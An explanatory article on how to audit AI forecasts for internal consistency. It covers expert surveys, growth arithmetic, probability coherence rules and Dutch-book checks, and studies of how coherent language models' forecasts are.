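# Checking AI forecasts for consistency between predicted capabilities and predicted economic effects

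## What it means for an AI forecast to contradict itself

AI forecasts usually combine a capability claim and an economic claim. The capability claim is about what AI systems will be able to do by some date, at a given cost and reliability. The economic claim is about how fast research and the economy will grow once such systems exist. Computer scientists tend to work on capabilities and economists on growth, so a forecaster who takes a number from each field can easily end up with two inconsistent numbers. Checking a forecast for consistency means asking whether both claims could come true together.

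*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, March 2026) surveyed economists on the likelihood of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and on how fast the US economy would grow. On average, they gave moderate or rapid progress a 61 percent chance. Even in the moderate scenario, AI could do almost any freelance software job that takes an experienced person five days, as cheaply and reliably as the person. Yet the median growth forecast was 2.5 percent a year for both the late 2020s and the late 2040s, compared with 2.4 percent over the five years to 2025. Karger and colleagues call this an apparent tension.

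The answers look incompatible because labour is the largest input to production, and a machine that can do a person's job adds to the supply of labour. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) considers an AI that can do every task a human can, including physical tasks, which Cunningham considers pretty close to the survey's rapid scenario. If there were 100 million such AI workers in 2030 and their number doubled every year, the total supply of labour would soon roughly double every year too. In the standard textbook production function, where labour earns two-thirds of income, doubling labour multiplies output by 2^(2/3), a rise of about 59 percent. (Cunningham's draft puts the rise at a third, which is too low.) The economists' median forecast for annual growth in the late 2040s, assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, was 3.5 percent.

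Several things could reconcile these forecasts. Most of the 61 percent belongs to the moderate scenario; the economists gave rapid progress only 14 percent. The growth figure is a median, which barely moves with a 14 percent chance of something enormous. Karger and colleagues also told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, whether or not anyone had adopted it. In their written explanations, the economists most often cited slow and uneven diffusion, with electrification and the personal computer as precedents. Some also cited an ageing population, trade wars or shortages of energy and chips. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) deliberately hold a similar position. They think an explosion in capabilities is already under way but still regard 4 to 5 percent as a reasonable baseline for growth over the next 10 to 15 years.

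### Growth rates, GDP and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the goods and services a country produces in a given period, and real GDP adjusts that total for inflation. Because growth compounds, doubling times give a better feel for it than annual rates do. Output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years at an annual growth rate g, or very roughly 70 divided by the rate in percent. Doubling takes 28 years at 2.5 percent growth and 20 years at 3.5 percent. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes an extreme scenario in which growth reaches 15 percent by 2030, which would double output in five years if it lasted. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses "explosive" only for growth of 30 percent or more, which doubles output in under three years.

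Because GDP is a total, a small sector can grow very fast without changing it much. In June 2026, the newsletter Import AI described a paper that estimated the US "AI economy" was growing 2,000 percent a year and found this growth largely invisible in the GDP statistics.

Economists also distinguish growth effects from level effects. A growth effect raises the growth rate permanently, or at least for a long time. A level effect raises output to a higher level once, after which growth returns to its old rate. Growth is still faster during that rise, by an amount that depends on how long the rise takes. If AI eventually doubles output, it adds about 7 percentage points to annual growth when the doubling takes ten years, and about 1.4 points when it takes fifty. So two forecasters could agree on everything AI will be able to do and still predict very different growth rates for 2035.

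GDP can rise because more people work, because they have more equipment, or because the same people and equipment produce more. Total factor productivity (TFP), meaning output per unit of labour and capital combined, measures the last of these. GDP growth and TFP growth are easy to confuse. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists estimates of AI's annual contribution to growth that range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points, but the 0.07, from the economist Daron Acemoglu, is TFP growth, and the 30, from the research group Epoch AI, is growth in total world output. The gap would be somewhat smaller if both estimates used the same measure, but it would still be huge.

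Most growth theory traces total factor productivity (TFP) to research. Unlike a machine tool, an idea can be used by everybody at once, so one drug design or chip layout raises productivity wherever firms apply it. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) explains this plainly. Research effort is therefore an input to growth alongside labour and capital, but it has diminishing returns because ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. In semi-endogenous growth models, which include this effect, steady growth needs ever more research effort. Until recently almost all of that effort came from people, so it depended on the size of the population. With AI systems that can do research, it would depend on computing power.

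### Coherence and accuracy

A forecast is coherent if all its parts can be true together, even if some of them turn out to be false. Someone who expected in 2019 that language models would stay useless, and that growth would therefore not change, held a coherent view but was wrong about the models. Vagueness also makes coherence easy, since a forecast with no dates or numbers makes few claims that could contradict each other.

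If a forecast contradicts itself, at least one part of it must be wrong whatever happens. An auditor can establish this without waiting for the predicted dates or knowing which part is wrong. That is useful because it is still hard to judge how accurate AI forecasts are. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, rates both specific timeline predictions and economic impact forecasts as low in reliability. It rates the timelines low because they have no track record and change a great deal with their parameters.

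The most direct way to prove that two claims are consistent is to build a model in which both are true. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) does this for fast capability gains and slow economic change. In its model, every human and machine has a profile of abilities, and firms form around whatever combinations work. AI can improve rapidly across many domains with relatively little economic change until it crosses particular thresholds, such as the ability to coordinate work. Firms can then reorganise suddenly and on a very large scale. The combination is therefore possible, but whether the actual economy resembles the model is a separate question about accuracy. The paper explicitly presents its scenarios as consequences of the model's assumptions, not as forecasts.

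### Three kinds of fault

Some forecasts break the rules of probability. If a forecaster gives even odds to a fast world, with average growth of 8 percent, and a slow world, with average growth of 2 percent, the overall average has to be 5 percent. An overall forecast of 2.5 percent would be wrong regardless of the facts about AI or economics. Karger and colleagues checked that each respondent's scenario probabilities summed to one, looked for clashes between the overall forecasts and the scenario forecasts, and invited people to revise the answers that failed. The group results hardly changed, so these errors probably don't explain the puzzle in their survey.

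A forecaster may instead leave out a feedback loop. Economists call a quantity exogenous when they feed it into a model from outside, and endogenous when the model determines it, so that it can respond to everything else in the model. Suppose someone predicts AI systems as good as human researchers, but takes the pace of research from a projection in which research effort is exogenous. The economic half of the forecast then omits the research those AI systems would do. Making research effort endogenous allows for the loop that Erdil and Besiroglu describe, in which higher output pays for more AI workers, who produce more output and more ideas, which raise output again.

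The economists' forecasts for the survey's rapid scenario may be inconsistent with the capabilities it describes. In that scenario, autonomous researchers compress years of work into months or even days, yet the economists' median forecast for TFP growth is 2.5 percent a year by the late 2040s, one percentage point above their unconditional forecast. That forecast could still be right, depending on how research effort turns into ideas. Working this out takes an equation, and a forecaster who has never considered the question has no grounds for the number.

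Forecasters probably overlook the feedback loop from AI to AI research most often when they extend trend lines. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) points out that when AI capability is plotted against time, time stands in for several inputs that have all been growing rapidly, including staff, data, investment and computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train a model has doubled about every six months. The slope of the line reflects what those inputs achieved while people did nearly all the research. Anyone who extends the line assumes that the inputs will keep growing at the same pace and that AI's own contribution to research will stay as small as it was. Progress will be faster than the line predicts if AI starts to do a substantial share of the research, and slower if money or chips run short. The two errors might cancel out, but a forecaster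 who relies on that should argue for it.

Fitting an elaborate model to past data does not remove the problem. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) discusses a growth model by the economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, who calibrated it on more than 40 years of data and found that output would be only about 4 percent higher by 2040. Ideas feed back into research in their model, but the parameters that govern how research produces ideas come from decades in which AI did not help scientists search the literature or choose experiments. Those parameters may not hold once it does.

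A forecast can also contradict itself by assuming inputs that the economy it predicts could not pay for. Suppose a forecaster expects training compute to double every six months for another ten years, which is 20 doublings. Erdil and Besiroglu use a figure of roughly two and a half years for the price of computing to halve, so the price would halve four times in that period. The cost of a training run would then double 16 times, growing by a factor of about 65,000, from $1 billion to around $65 trillion. Karger and colleagues put the whole US economy at $43.7 trillion in 2050 if growth follows the economists' median forecast. Explosive growth might supply the money, but then the forecaster could not also predict modest growth.

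### The implied assumption

Audits rarely end in a proven contradiction. More often, they show that a forecast's predicted capabilities and economic effects are consistent only if some other quantity has a particular value that the forecaster never mentioned. That value is the forecast's implied assumption.

The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two papers that use the same formula for AI's effect on TFP. Their forecasts are both coherent but very different, because they use different values for the formula's inputs. Acemoglu's inputs, as Cunningham summarises them, are that AI could affect 20 percent of tasks, that firms will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, and that automation saves 27 percent of the labour cost of each. The first two figures imply that 4.6 percent of all tasks will be automated. Applying the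 labour saving and adjusting for labour's share of costs gives a TFP increase of about 0.7 percent over the whole decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel read the evidence on these inputs differently and get a median estimate of 0.68 percentage points a year.

The formula can also be used to work out what a TFP forecast implies about the share of tasks AI will do, or how much it will save on each. If TFP rises by 10 percent over the decade and AI saves as much per task as Acemoglu assumes, AI must take over about 65 percent of all tasks. A forecaster who expects AI to do half of all tasks, but still predicts Acemoglu's 0.7 percent rise in TFP, must believe that AI saves only about 2.5 percent of the labour cost of each task it does.

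Economists' favourite explanation for modest growth is slow diffusion, which can be tested the same way. Cunningham supposes that the economy closes half the gap between actual and potential output every 20 years, or about 3.5 percent of the gap each year. If potential output doubles annually, after five years it is 32 times its starting level, and 3.5 percent of the gap is more than the whole original economy. For growth to be only 3.5 percent at that point, closing half the gap would have to take about 600 years. A lag of any familiar length therefore cannot explain such low growth on its own. An economist who expects 3.5 percent growth in the rapid scenario must also have another reason, most likely that AI would still leave important tasks to people, or that the supply of AI labour would grow far more slowly than Cunningham assumes. Cunningham replies to the first that an AI which leaves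 such tasks undone is not yet the AI in the thought experiment. This seems fair, but the disagreement is then about what the survey's scenario describes.

Karger and colleagues found that forecasters disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive. Beliefs about AI's economic effects therefore seem to account for most of the disagreement among experts.

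An auditor would run the checks in this order:

1. Write the forecast down as separate claims, each with a date, a cost and a level of reliability.
2. Test whether the probabilities obey the rules of probability.
3. Work out how much faster research should go if the capability claims come true.
4. Where the forecast contains less acceleration than that, see whether bottlenecks can explain the shortfall.
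5. Look inside any model behind the forecast for inputs that the modeller held fixed although AI would change them.
6. Trace the predicted capabilities through to output, and compare the result with the predicted growth of GDP and TFP.
7. Add up the money and computing power the forecast requires, and ask whether its own economy could supply them.

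## Writing the forecast down as claims that can be compared

Most public AI forecasts omit information an auditor needs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. That forecast gives a task and a date, but no probability or price. It also doesn't include how many of these researchers OpenAI could run, which matters because a million would speed up research far more than a hundred.

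Before running any checks, an auditor should try to write down:

- the task, including whether it covers physical work and how much of a job the AI must be able to do
- the date, and the probability that AI can do the task by then
- the cost, compared with paying a person
- the reliability, meaning how often the AI succeeds
- the number of AI workers that could run at once, which is the available computing power divided by what each worker needs
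- whether the claim is about ability or actual use
- the growth figure, with its own date and country, and whether it measures GDP or TFP.

The table fills in this template for the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May 2026. Respondents predicted when most of the survey's panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists.

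| Field | Median expert's forecast |
|---|---|
| Task | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its useful non-physical tasks |
| Probability | 80% before 2100 |
| Date | 2050, if it happens before 2100 (25% by 2039, 75% by 2065) |
| Cost | Up to five times the cost of equivalent human labour |
| Reliability | No success rate, only the comparison with professionals |
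| Number of AI workers | Not given |
| Ability or use | Ability: the system must be on sale, but firms need not have adopted it |
| Growth | Not given |

The 2050 median is easy to misquote because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Without that assumption, the probability of AGI by 2050 is about 40 percent, and the median falls in the late 2050s.

The cost limit greatly affects the economic claim. Suppose the equivalent human labour costs $100,000 a year. An AI worker could cost $500,000 a year and still count as AGI, but many firms would keep the person. At that price, the 100 million AI workers in Cunningham's thought experiment would cost $50 trillion a year, more than the $43.7 trillion US economy that the economists' growth forecasts imply for 2050. So someone could consistently expect both this kind of AGI and little extra growth in 2050.

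Another question in the same survey does specify a reliability. It asked when an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, and the median expert said 2030. The experts' median forecast of this task length for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. Claims this specific can be checked quickly. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

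### Research AI could do and research it does

"Automated AI research" can mean that AI is able to do the research or that it is actually used to do it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define "R&D automatability" as the point when AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. They add that people might still do the research even then, because of regulation or slow diffusion.

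Chan and colleagues define AI R&D automation as the use of AI to carry out parts of the research process, which includes choosing ideas, designing and running experiments, and analysing results. The term covers everything from an AI that suggests hypotheses to teams of AI systems that do all the work. By this definition AI research is already partly automated, so forecasters who use the term have to specify which stages they mean and how much of each stage is automated.

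The evidence for the two kinds of claim also differs. Chan and colleagues treat capability tests as leading indicators of whether AI could automate research. To measure how far AI has automated it, they propose metrics such as how researchers spend their time, how many researchers a company employs, and what share of research spending goes to capital instead of staff. They also cite Alphabet's figure that AI generates half of the new code at Google. That figure measures use, but only in coding, and it doesn't cover who chose the experiments.

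AI speeds up research only to the extent that labs use it. If AI could do all AI research from 2030 but labs had handed over only half of it by 2035, a forecast of research speed for 2035 should assume that AI does half the research.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising for AI research benchmarks, from the broad ones needed for other economically valuable tasks. Someone who predicts both automated AI research and ordinary GDP growth may mean only the narrow kind, so the task field needs to be specific.

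### A survey with two dates for nearly the same milestone

Small differences in wording can produce what looks like a huge contradiction. The best-known case is an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The survey followed waves in 2016 and 2022 and seems to be the newest with published results. Replying in July 2025 to AlexChalk's forum question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Katja Grace wrote that results from a 2024 wave "should be out soon".

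AI Impacts contacted people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 15 percent of them responded. Most questions went to random subsets of the respondents. One group estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence. Another group estimated when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

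Each respondent gave three answers, each pairing a year with a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve reaches 50 percent in 2047 for every task (1,714 responses) and in 2116 for every occupation (774 responses).

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 69 years later. The gap exceeded 60 years in all three survey waves, starting with the one reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

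Many readers will have seen only the earlier date, which is the one for tasks. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, looked at 20 publications that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave at least one of the two dates, and six of those gave only the date for tasks.

In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 298 respondents also estimated the chance that machine intelligence would dramatically speed up global technological improvement, for example by a factor of ten, after the tasks milestone. Their median answers were 20 percent within two years of the milestone and 80 percent within thirty. A separate group of 299 judged the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Twenty-nine percent thought the argument likely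 to be broadly correct, 24 percent gave it about even odds and 47 percent thought it unlikely.

The milestone is about ability, and two years might not be long enough to build and deploy the machines. The respondents may also have expected bottlenecks. Either reason could explain why the figure is only 20 percent, even though the machines could do all research better and more cheaply than people.

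### Testing the explanations for the gap

The way people gave their answers affected the forecasts a lot, but it does not alone explain the gap between tasks and occupations. Half the respondents named the years by which a milestone would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being reached, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. For the tasks milestone, the 50 percent date was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. But Adamczewski's tables of the raw answers show a wide gap within each format. The median respondent who named years put a 50 percent chance 20 years away for tasks and 70 years away for occupations. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30 percent for tasks and 2 percent for occupations.

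Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This instruction can't be the main explanation either. In the fixed-years format, the average chance within 20 years was 34.7 percent for tasks and 12.3 percent for occupations. The instruction could explain that gap by itself only if respondents put the chance of a major disruption within 20 years at roughly 65 percent.

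A more popular explanation is that respondents took "full automation" to mean that firms had actually replaced the workers. Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI* favours this explanation and gives the later date little weight. Some respondents probably did ignore the instruction about adoption. But the same block of questions used the same definition of "fully automatable" for retail salespeople, and the median answer for them in the fixed-years format was a 50 percent chance within 20 years. Respondents apparently didn't add many decades for adoption in that case.

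Grace and colleagues also suggest that people may think of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks. The survey asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. Their answers fell most often into computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences, so most of them don't seem to have been thinking of physical work.

That request may itself have pushed the date back. Respondents considered four particular occupations and then named an especially hard one, all before estimating a date for every occupation. The people who answered about "every task" had no such prompt. A different result from the survey fits this explanation: the forecast for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics was 27 years, three years later than the forecast for every task. (Machines could in principle outperform mathematicians without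 solving such a problem, so this isn't quite a contradiction.)

Including the hardest tasks can add decades to a forecast. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey in which the median respondent gave a 50 percent chance that AI could automate 90 percent of human tasks in 25 years, and 99 percent in 50. If people read "every task" as "nearly every task" but take "every occupation" literally, their forecasts for the two would differ widely. No experiment has isolated this effect, though.

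The most likely explanation is that the occupations question drew respondents' attention to the hardest cases, though some may also have been thinking of adoption.

It is harder to say whether the respondents were incoherent. Grace and colleagues removed 555 answers in which the probability of a milestone fell as time passed, which is impossible, so errors of that kind didn't cause the gap. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves about the two dates. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. The contradiction is therefore in the collective forecast, which depends heavily on the wording. To find out whether individuals would contradict themselves, a survey would have to ask the same people both questions.

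Adamczewski prefers to pool the two sets of answers, which gives a median of 2073. That may be reasonable for a headline, but 2073 isn't the median answer to either question, so an auditor should keep the dates separate and record the exact wording of each question. Even 2116 is close to few respondents' views. Adamczewski found that the probabilities for occupations in 2080 and 2100 formed two large clusters, one near zero and one near one.

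### Mixing one person's dates with another's growth rates

Joining the survey's medians produces a strange forecast in which machines outperform people at every task in 2047, technology is probably improving ten times faster by 2077, and some occupations still can't be automated until 2116. None of the respondents gave this forecast, which combines answers from different people.

Combining several people's forecasts can create a contradiction even when each person's views are consistent. Suppose Ana expects human-level AI by 2040 and thinks it would cause explosive growth, so she predicts explosive growth. Ben also expects the AI but thinks bottlenecks would keep growth normal. Carla thinks such AI would cause explosive growth but doesn't expect it by 2040, so she also predicts normal growth. Two of the three expect the AI, two think it would cause explosive growth, and two predict normal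 growth, so the majority views contradict each other.

The same mistake is easy to make with published forecasts. An article might combine the AI researchers' date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence with the 3.5 percent growth forecast by economists in the 2026 survey, then accuse "experts" of ignoring the consequences of AI. The date also depends on which AI experts are surveyed. In a forecasting survey that Epoch AI reviewed, half the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, 17 years before the date from Grace and colleagues.

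An auditor should fill in a separate template for each forecaster, which requires surveys that ask the same people about both capabilities and economic effects. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, ran a small pilot of this kind with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts and ten superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, predicted both the acceleration of AI research and its effects on society. Auditors could also use panels that survey the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute was able to match 264 participants across two waves nine months apart, and the same matching could link a person's AGI date from one wave to their growth forecast from another. If only group medians are available, a clash between them shows that the groups disagree, but the auditor can't attribute it to a particular forecaster.

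## Checking that the probabilities agree with one another

Once an auditor has one forecaster's claims in writing, the auditor can check whether the numbers follow the rules of probability. The check takes only arithmetic, so the forecaster has little room to dispute a failure.

In the table, A and B are any two events. Each scenario i has a probability pᵢ, an average growth rate μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ, which is the typical distance of outcomes from their average. Without a subscript, μ and σ describe the forecast across all scenarios.

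| Rule | Formula | A forecast that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario probabilities sum to one | p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = 1 | Slow progress 40%, moderate 45%, rapid 25% |
| A later deadline is at least as likely as an earlier one | P(by 2030) ≤ P(by 2035) | Human-level AI research by 2030: 40%; by 2035: 35% |
| The overall probability is the weighted average of the conditional ones | P(B) = P(A) × P(B if A) + P(not A) × P(B if not A) | A: 50%; B if A: 60%; B if not A: 20%; B overall: 30% (should be 40%) |
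| The overall average is the weighted average of the scenario averages | μ = p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂ + … | 20% chance of 10% growth, 80% chance of 2% growth, 2.5% overall (should be 3.6%) |
| The overall spread is large enough to contain the scenarios | σ² = sum of pᵢσᵢ² + sum of pᵢ(μᵢ − μ)² | Even odds of exactly 2% and exactly 8% growth, overall standard deviation 1 (should be 3) |

These rules are easy to misapply. The scenarios must cover every possibility without overlapping. The deadline rule applies only to conditions that stay true once they are met. An AI milestone reached by 2030 still counts in 2035, but growth could exceed 10 percent in 2030 and then fall back. The averaging rule for growth holds for means, but many surveys collect medians. The overall median only has to lie between the lowest and highest scenario medians.

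### Bets that lose money for certain

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40 percent chance of human-level AI research by 2030 and, if that happens, a 50 percent chance that annual growth will exceed 10 percent at some point by 2035. The chance of both is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percent. Fast growth could also happen without the AI, so its overall probability must be at least 20 percent. If the forecaster puts it at 5 percent, the three probabilities are inconsistent.

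The traditional way to prove this is with bets. A theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti states that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody can construct a "Dutch book" against it, meaning a set of bets at those odds that loses money whatever happens. The forecaster in the example should regard all of these bets as fair:

- **Growth bet:** sell, for $5, a ticket that pays $100 if growth exceeds 10 percent.
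- **AI bet:** buy, for $20, a ticket that pays $50 if human-level AI research arrives by 2030.
- **Conditional bet:** buy, for $50, a ticket that pays $100 if growth exceeds 10 percent, with a full refund if the AI doesn't arrive by 2030.

| What happens | Growth bet | AI bet | Conditional bet | Forecaster's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and fast growth | −$95 | +$30 | +$50 | −$15 |
| AI, no fast growth | +$5 | +$30 | −$50 | −$15 |
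| Fast growth, no AI | −$95 | −$20 | $0 | −$115 |
| Neither | +$5 | −$20 | $0 | −$15 |

The forecaster loses at least $15 in every case, which is the difference between 20 and 5 percent on a $100 ticket. The bets don't show which number is wrong. A forecaster who wants to keep the 5 percent could lower the chance of fast growth given the AI to 12.5 percent or less, or lower the chance of the AI to 10 percent or less. Either change is defensible, but the forecaster has to choose one and explain it.

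When the list of claims is long, a computer can search for bets that guarantee a profit. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) does this with a linear program, a standard optimisation method, which finds the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked. In the paper's example, a language model gave a 40 percent chance that a stock's return would land in one range, 38.33 percent for the range next to it, and 81.67 percent for the two combined. The two parts sum to 78.33 percent. A bettor who stakes a third of a dollar on each part and a third against the whole is guaranteed a profit of about 1.1 cents.

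That profit also measures the size of the contradiction. The smallest adjustment that would make the model's probabilities coherent is to move each by about 1.1 percentage points. For the AI forecaster, the adjustment is 7.5 points, after the auditor replaces the conditional claim with the 20 percent chance of both events. An auditor can reasonably ignore a one-point contradiction, which could come from rounding, but not a 7.5-point one.

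### An overall forecast with no room for the rapid scenario

A forecast can satisfy the averaging rule and still be impossible. Suppose someone gives rapid AI progress a 30 percent chance and, in that case, expects average growth of 8 percent with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Suppose they also forecast overall growth of 3 percent with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points.

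The averaging rule implies average growth of (3 − 0.3 × 8) / 0.7, or about 0.86 percent, in the remaining cases. That is gloomy but possible. The trouble comes with the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. If v is the variance in the remaining cases, the spread rule requires:

1.2² = 0.3 × 2² + 0.7 × v + 0.3 × 0.7 × (8 − 0.86)²

The left side is 1.44. On the right, the first term is 1.2 and the last is about 10.7, so v would have to be about −15, but a variance can't be negative. Even if growth in every remaining case were exactly 0.86 percent, the overall standard deviation would be about 3.5.

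The most likely cause is that the forecaster based the overall numbers on an ordinary economy and left out the rapid scenario. If growth without rapid progress averages 2.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.2, the overall forecast should average about 4.2 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.9.

Karger and colleagues ran this test on their survey, and 11 to 21 percent of economists' distributions failed it, depending on the question. They had asked each person for 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles and fitted a curve to the answers, using a normal (bell-shaped) curve for GDP growth. They acknowledge that the fitting could have caused some of the failures.

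The test can return a negative variance even when a person's forecasts are coherent. For example, someone might see a 5 percent chance of 15 percent growth and otherwise expect growth of around 2 percent, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Their overall 90th percentile is only about 3.6 percent, because the explosive cases all lie above it. A normal curve fitted to their percentiles has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, and the test then returns a negative variance.

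When a survey has collected percentiles, it is safer to test them directly. If rapid progress has a 30 percent chance, and median growth under rapid progress is 8 percent, then the overall chance of growth of 8 percent or more is at least 15 percent. The overall 90th percentile must therefore be at least 8 percent, whatever the shape of the distribution.

### How incoherence relates to accuracy

Much of the recent experimental work on these rules uses language models, partly because a researcher can ask a model thousands of related questions in separate sessions, so it can't see its earlier answers. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) compiled 380 forecasting questions, mostly from an existing dataset, with 1,220 variants. Some variants negated or reworded a question. Others asked about several years, such as how many people will have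 climbed Everest by 2028 and by 2032, or asked for conditional probabilities in both directions. GPT-4 broke the negation rule badly in 11 percent of cases and the conditional rule in 59 percent.

Fluri and colleagues used a different yardstick for each rule, which made the scores hard to compare. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, replaced these with two general measures. Their arbitrage metric is the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster, who acts as a market maker and adjusts prices by a logarithmic formula. If a forecaster gives an event probability a and its opposite probability b, the guaranteed profit is:

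−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

This formula gives zero when a and b sum to one. Probabilities of 50 and 60 percent give about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues set as the threshold for a failure. Probabilities of 89 and 1 percent also miss 100 percent by ten points but give about 0.057, because the formula gives more weight to errors near certainty.

Their frequentist metric allows for noise. A forecaster might simulate the future many times and report how often each event occurs. If the forecaster ran new simulations for every question, the answers would disagree slightly by chance. The metric measures an inconsistency in standard deviations of that chance error, scaled so that the number of simulations doesn't matter.

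To build the test, Paleka and colleagues took questions from the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus and generated more from news articles. GPT-4o then combined the questions into sets covering ten rules. The conditional rules required related questions, so the researchers had a model score each pair for relevance to avoid unrelated pairs, such as SpaceX's value and Sri Lanka's rice harvest. Another model call rejected sets that did not have the intended logical structure.

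They compared each model's inconsistency with its Brier score, the average squared gap between its probabilities and what happened. Across all ten rules, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the metric and the questions. It was strongest for the rule that multiplies a probability by a conditional probability, reaching 0.92. For the weighted-average rule, which matters most in AI forecasts, it ranged from −0.11 to 0.77. Some of the correlation exists because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

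Those scores are now out of date. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven recent models on the weighted-average rule. Each item contained records, such as a machine's inspection log, and the model estimated the probability of an event directly. In separate sessions, it estimated the probability of each hidden cause and the probability of the event given each cause. The direct estimate differed from the weighted average by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Smaller models did worse. Claude Haiku 5.5's typical gap was equivalent to about nine percentage points for an event near 50 percent.

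Potash also repeated some questions in three wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's mostly depended on the wording, while much of Gemini's persisted across wordings. The distinction also matters for human forecasters. Someone who gives a different number every week has an unstable opinion, and averaging several of their answers might remove the contradiction.

In the newer models, incoherence is still correlated with inaccuracy. Within each of Potash's seven models, larger gaps accompanied larger errors, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this correlation follows from arithmetic, because if two ways of calculating the same probability give different answers, at least one answer is wrong. Andrews and Sarkar compared 15 models on next-day stock returns and found a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy. None of these experiments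 could score forecasts for 2035 or 2050, so it is a guess that coherent forecasters will also do better on long-run AI questions.

### What to do with an answer that fails

The auditor should normally return an inconsistent set of probabilities to the forecaster, who knows the reasons behind each number. Karger and colleagues did this with everyone except the general public. They described the check that had flagged each answer and told people they could keep the answer if they meant it. People who spent a long time on revisions could receive an extra $50.

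Their seven checks tested both logical consistency and plausibility. The unemployment rate and three sectors' shares of the labour force cannot sum to more than 100 percent. Growth above 30 percent is possible but unusual, as is expecting AI to push an outcome in the opposite direction from more than 85 percent of respondents, yet both triggered a flag. Flags for unusual answers catch typing errors, but they may also nudge people with unusual views towards the majority, so an auditor should keep them separate from the logical tests.

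If people left their answers unchanged, Karger and colleagues discarded those for a given outcome and year only when the overall forecast lay outside the range of the scenario forecasts. The revisions and exclusions lowered economists' median growth forecast for the rapid scenario in 2030 from 3.5 to 3.3 percent and left their overall forecast at 2.5 percent.

However, the check on weighted averages was very loose. According to the appendix, a respondent failed only if the average implied by their scenarios differed from their overall forecast by more than five times that forecast. Someone with an overall forecast of 2.5 percent could pass with scenarios that implied an average of 15 percent. The small change in the results is therefore weak evidence that respondents' overall forecasts gave enough weight to their own rapid scenarios.

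If the forecaster isn't available, the auditor can replace the numbers with the nearest coherent set. This removes the contradiction but does little to improve accuracy. When Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tried it on GPT-5.1's forecasts in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, the Brier score improved by only 2.8 percent. They then trained a smaller model to revise each group of related forecasts after reading GPT-5.1's reasoning. That improved the score by 9.3 percent and removed 82 to 90 percent of the inconsistency, depending on the rule. Without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7 percent. The reasoning apparently helps identify which number should change, which is a good reason to ask human forecasters to explain theirs.

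Correcting forecasts to follow one consistency rule may not make them more consistent with others. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that replaced GPT-4o mini's answers with the trader's corrected prices. The corrected forecasts were more consistent on the rules used for the correction, but they were not reliably more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

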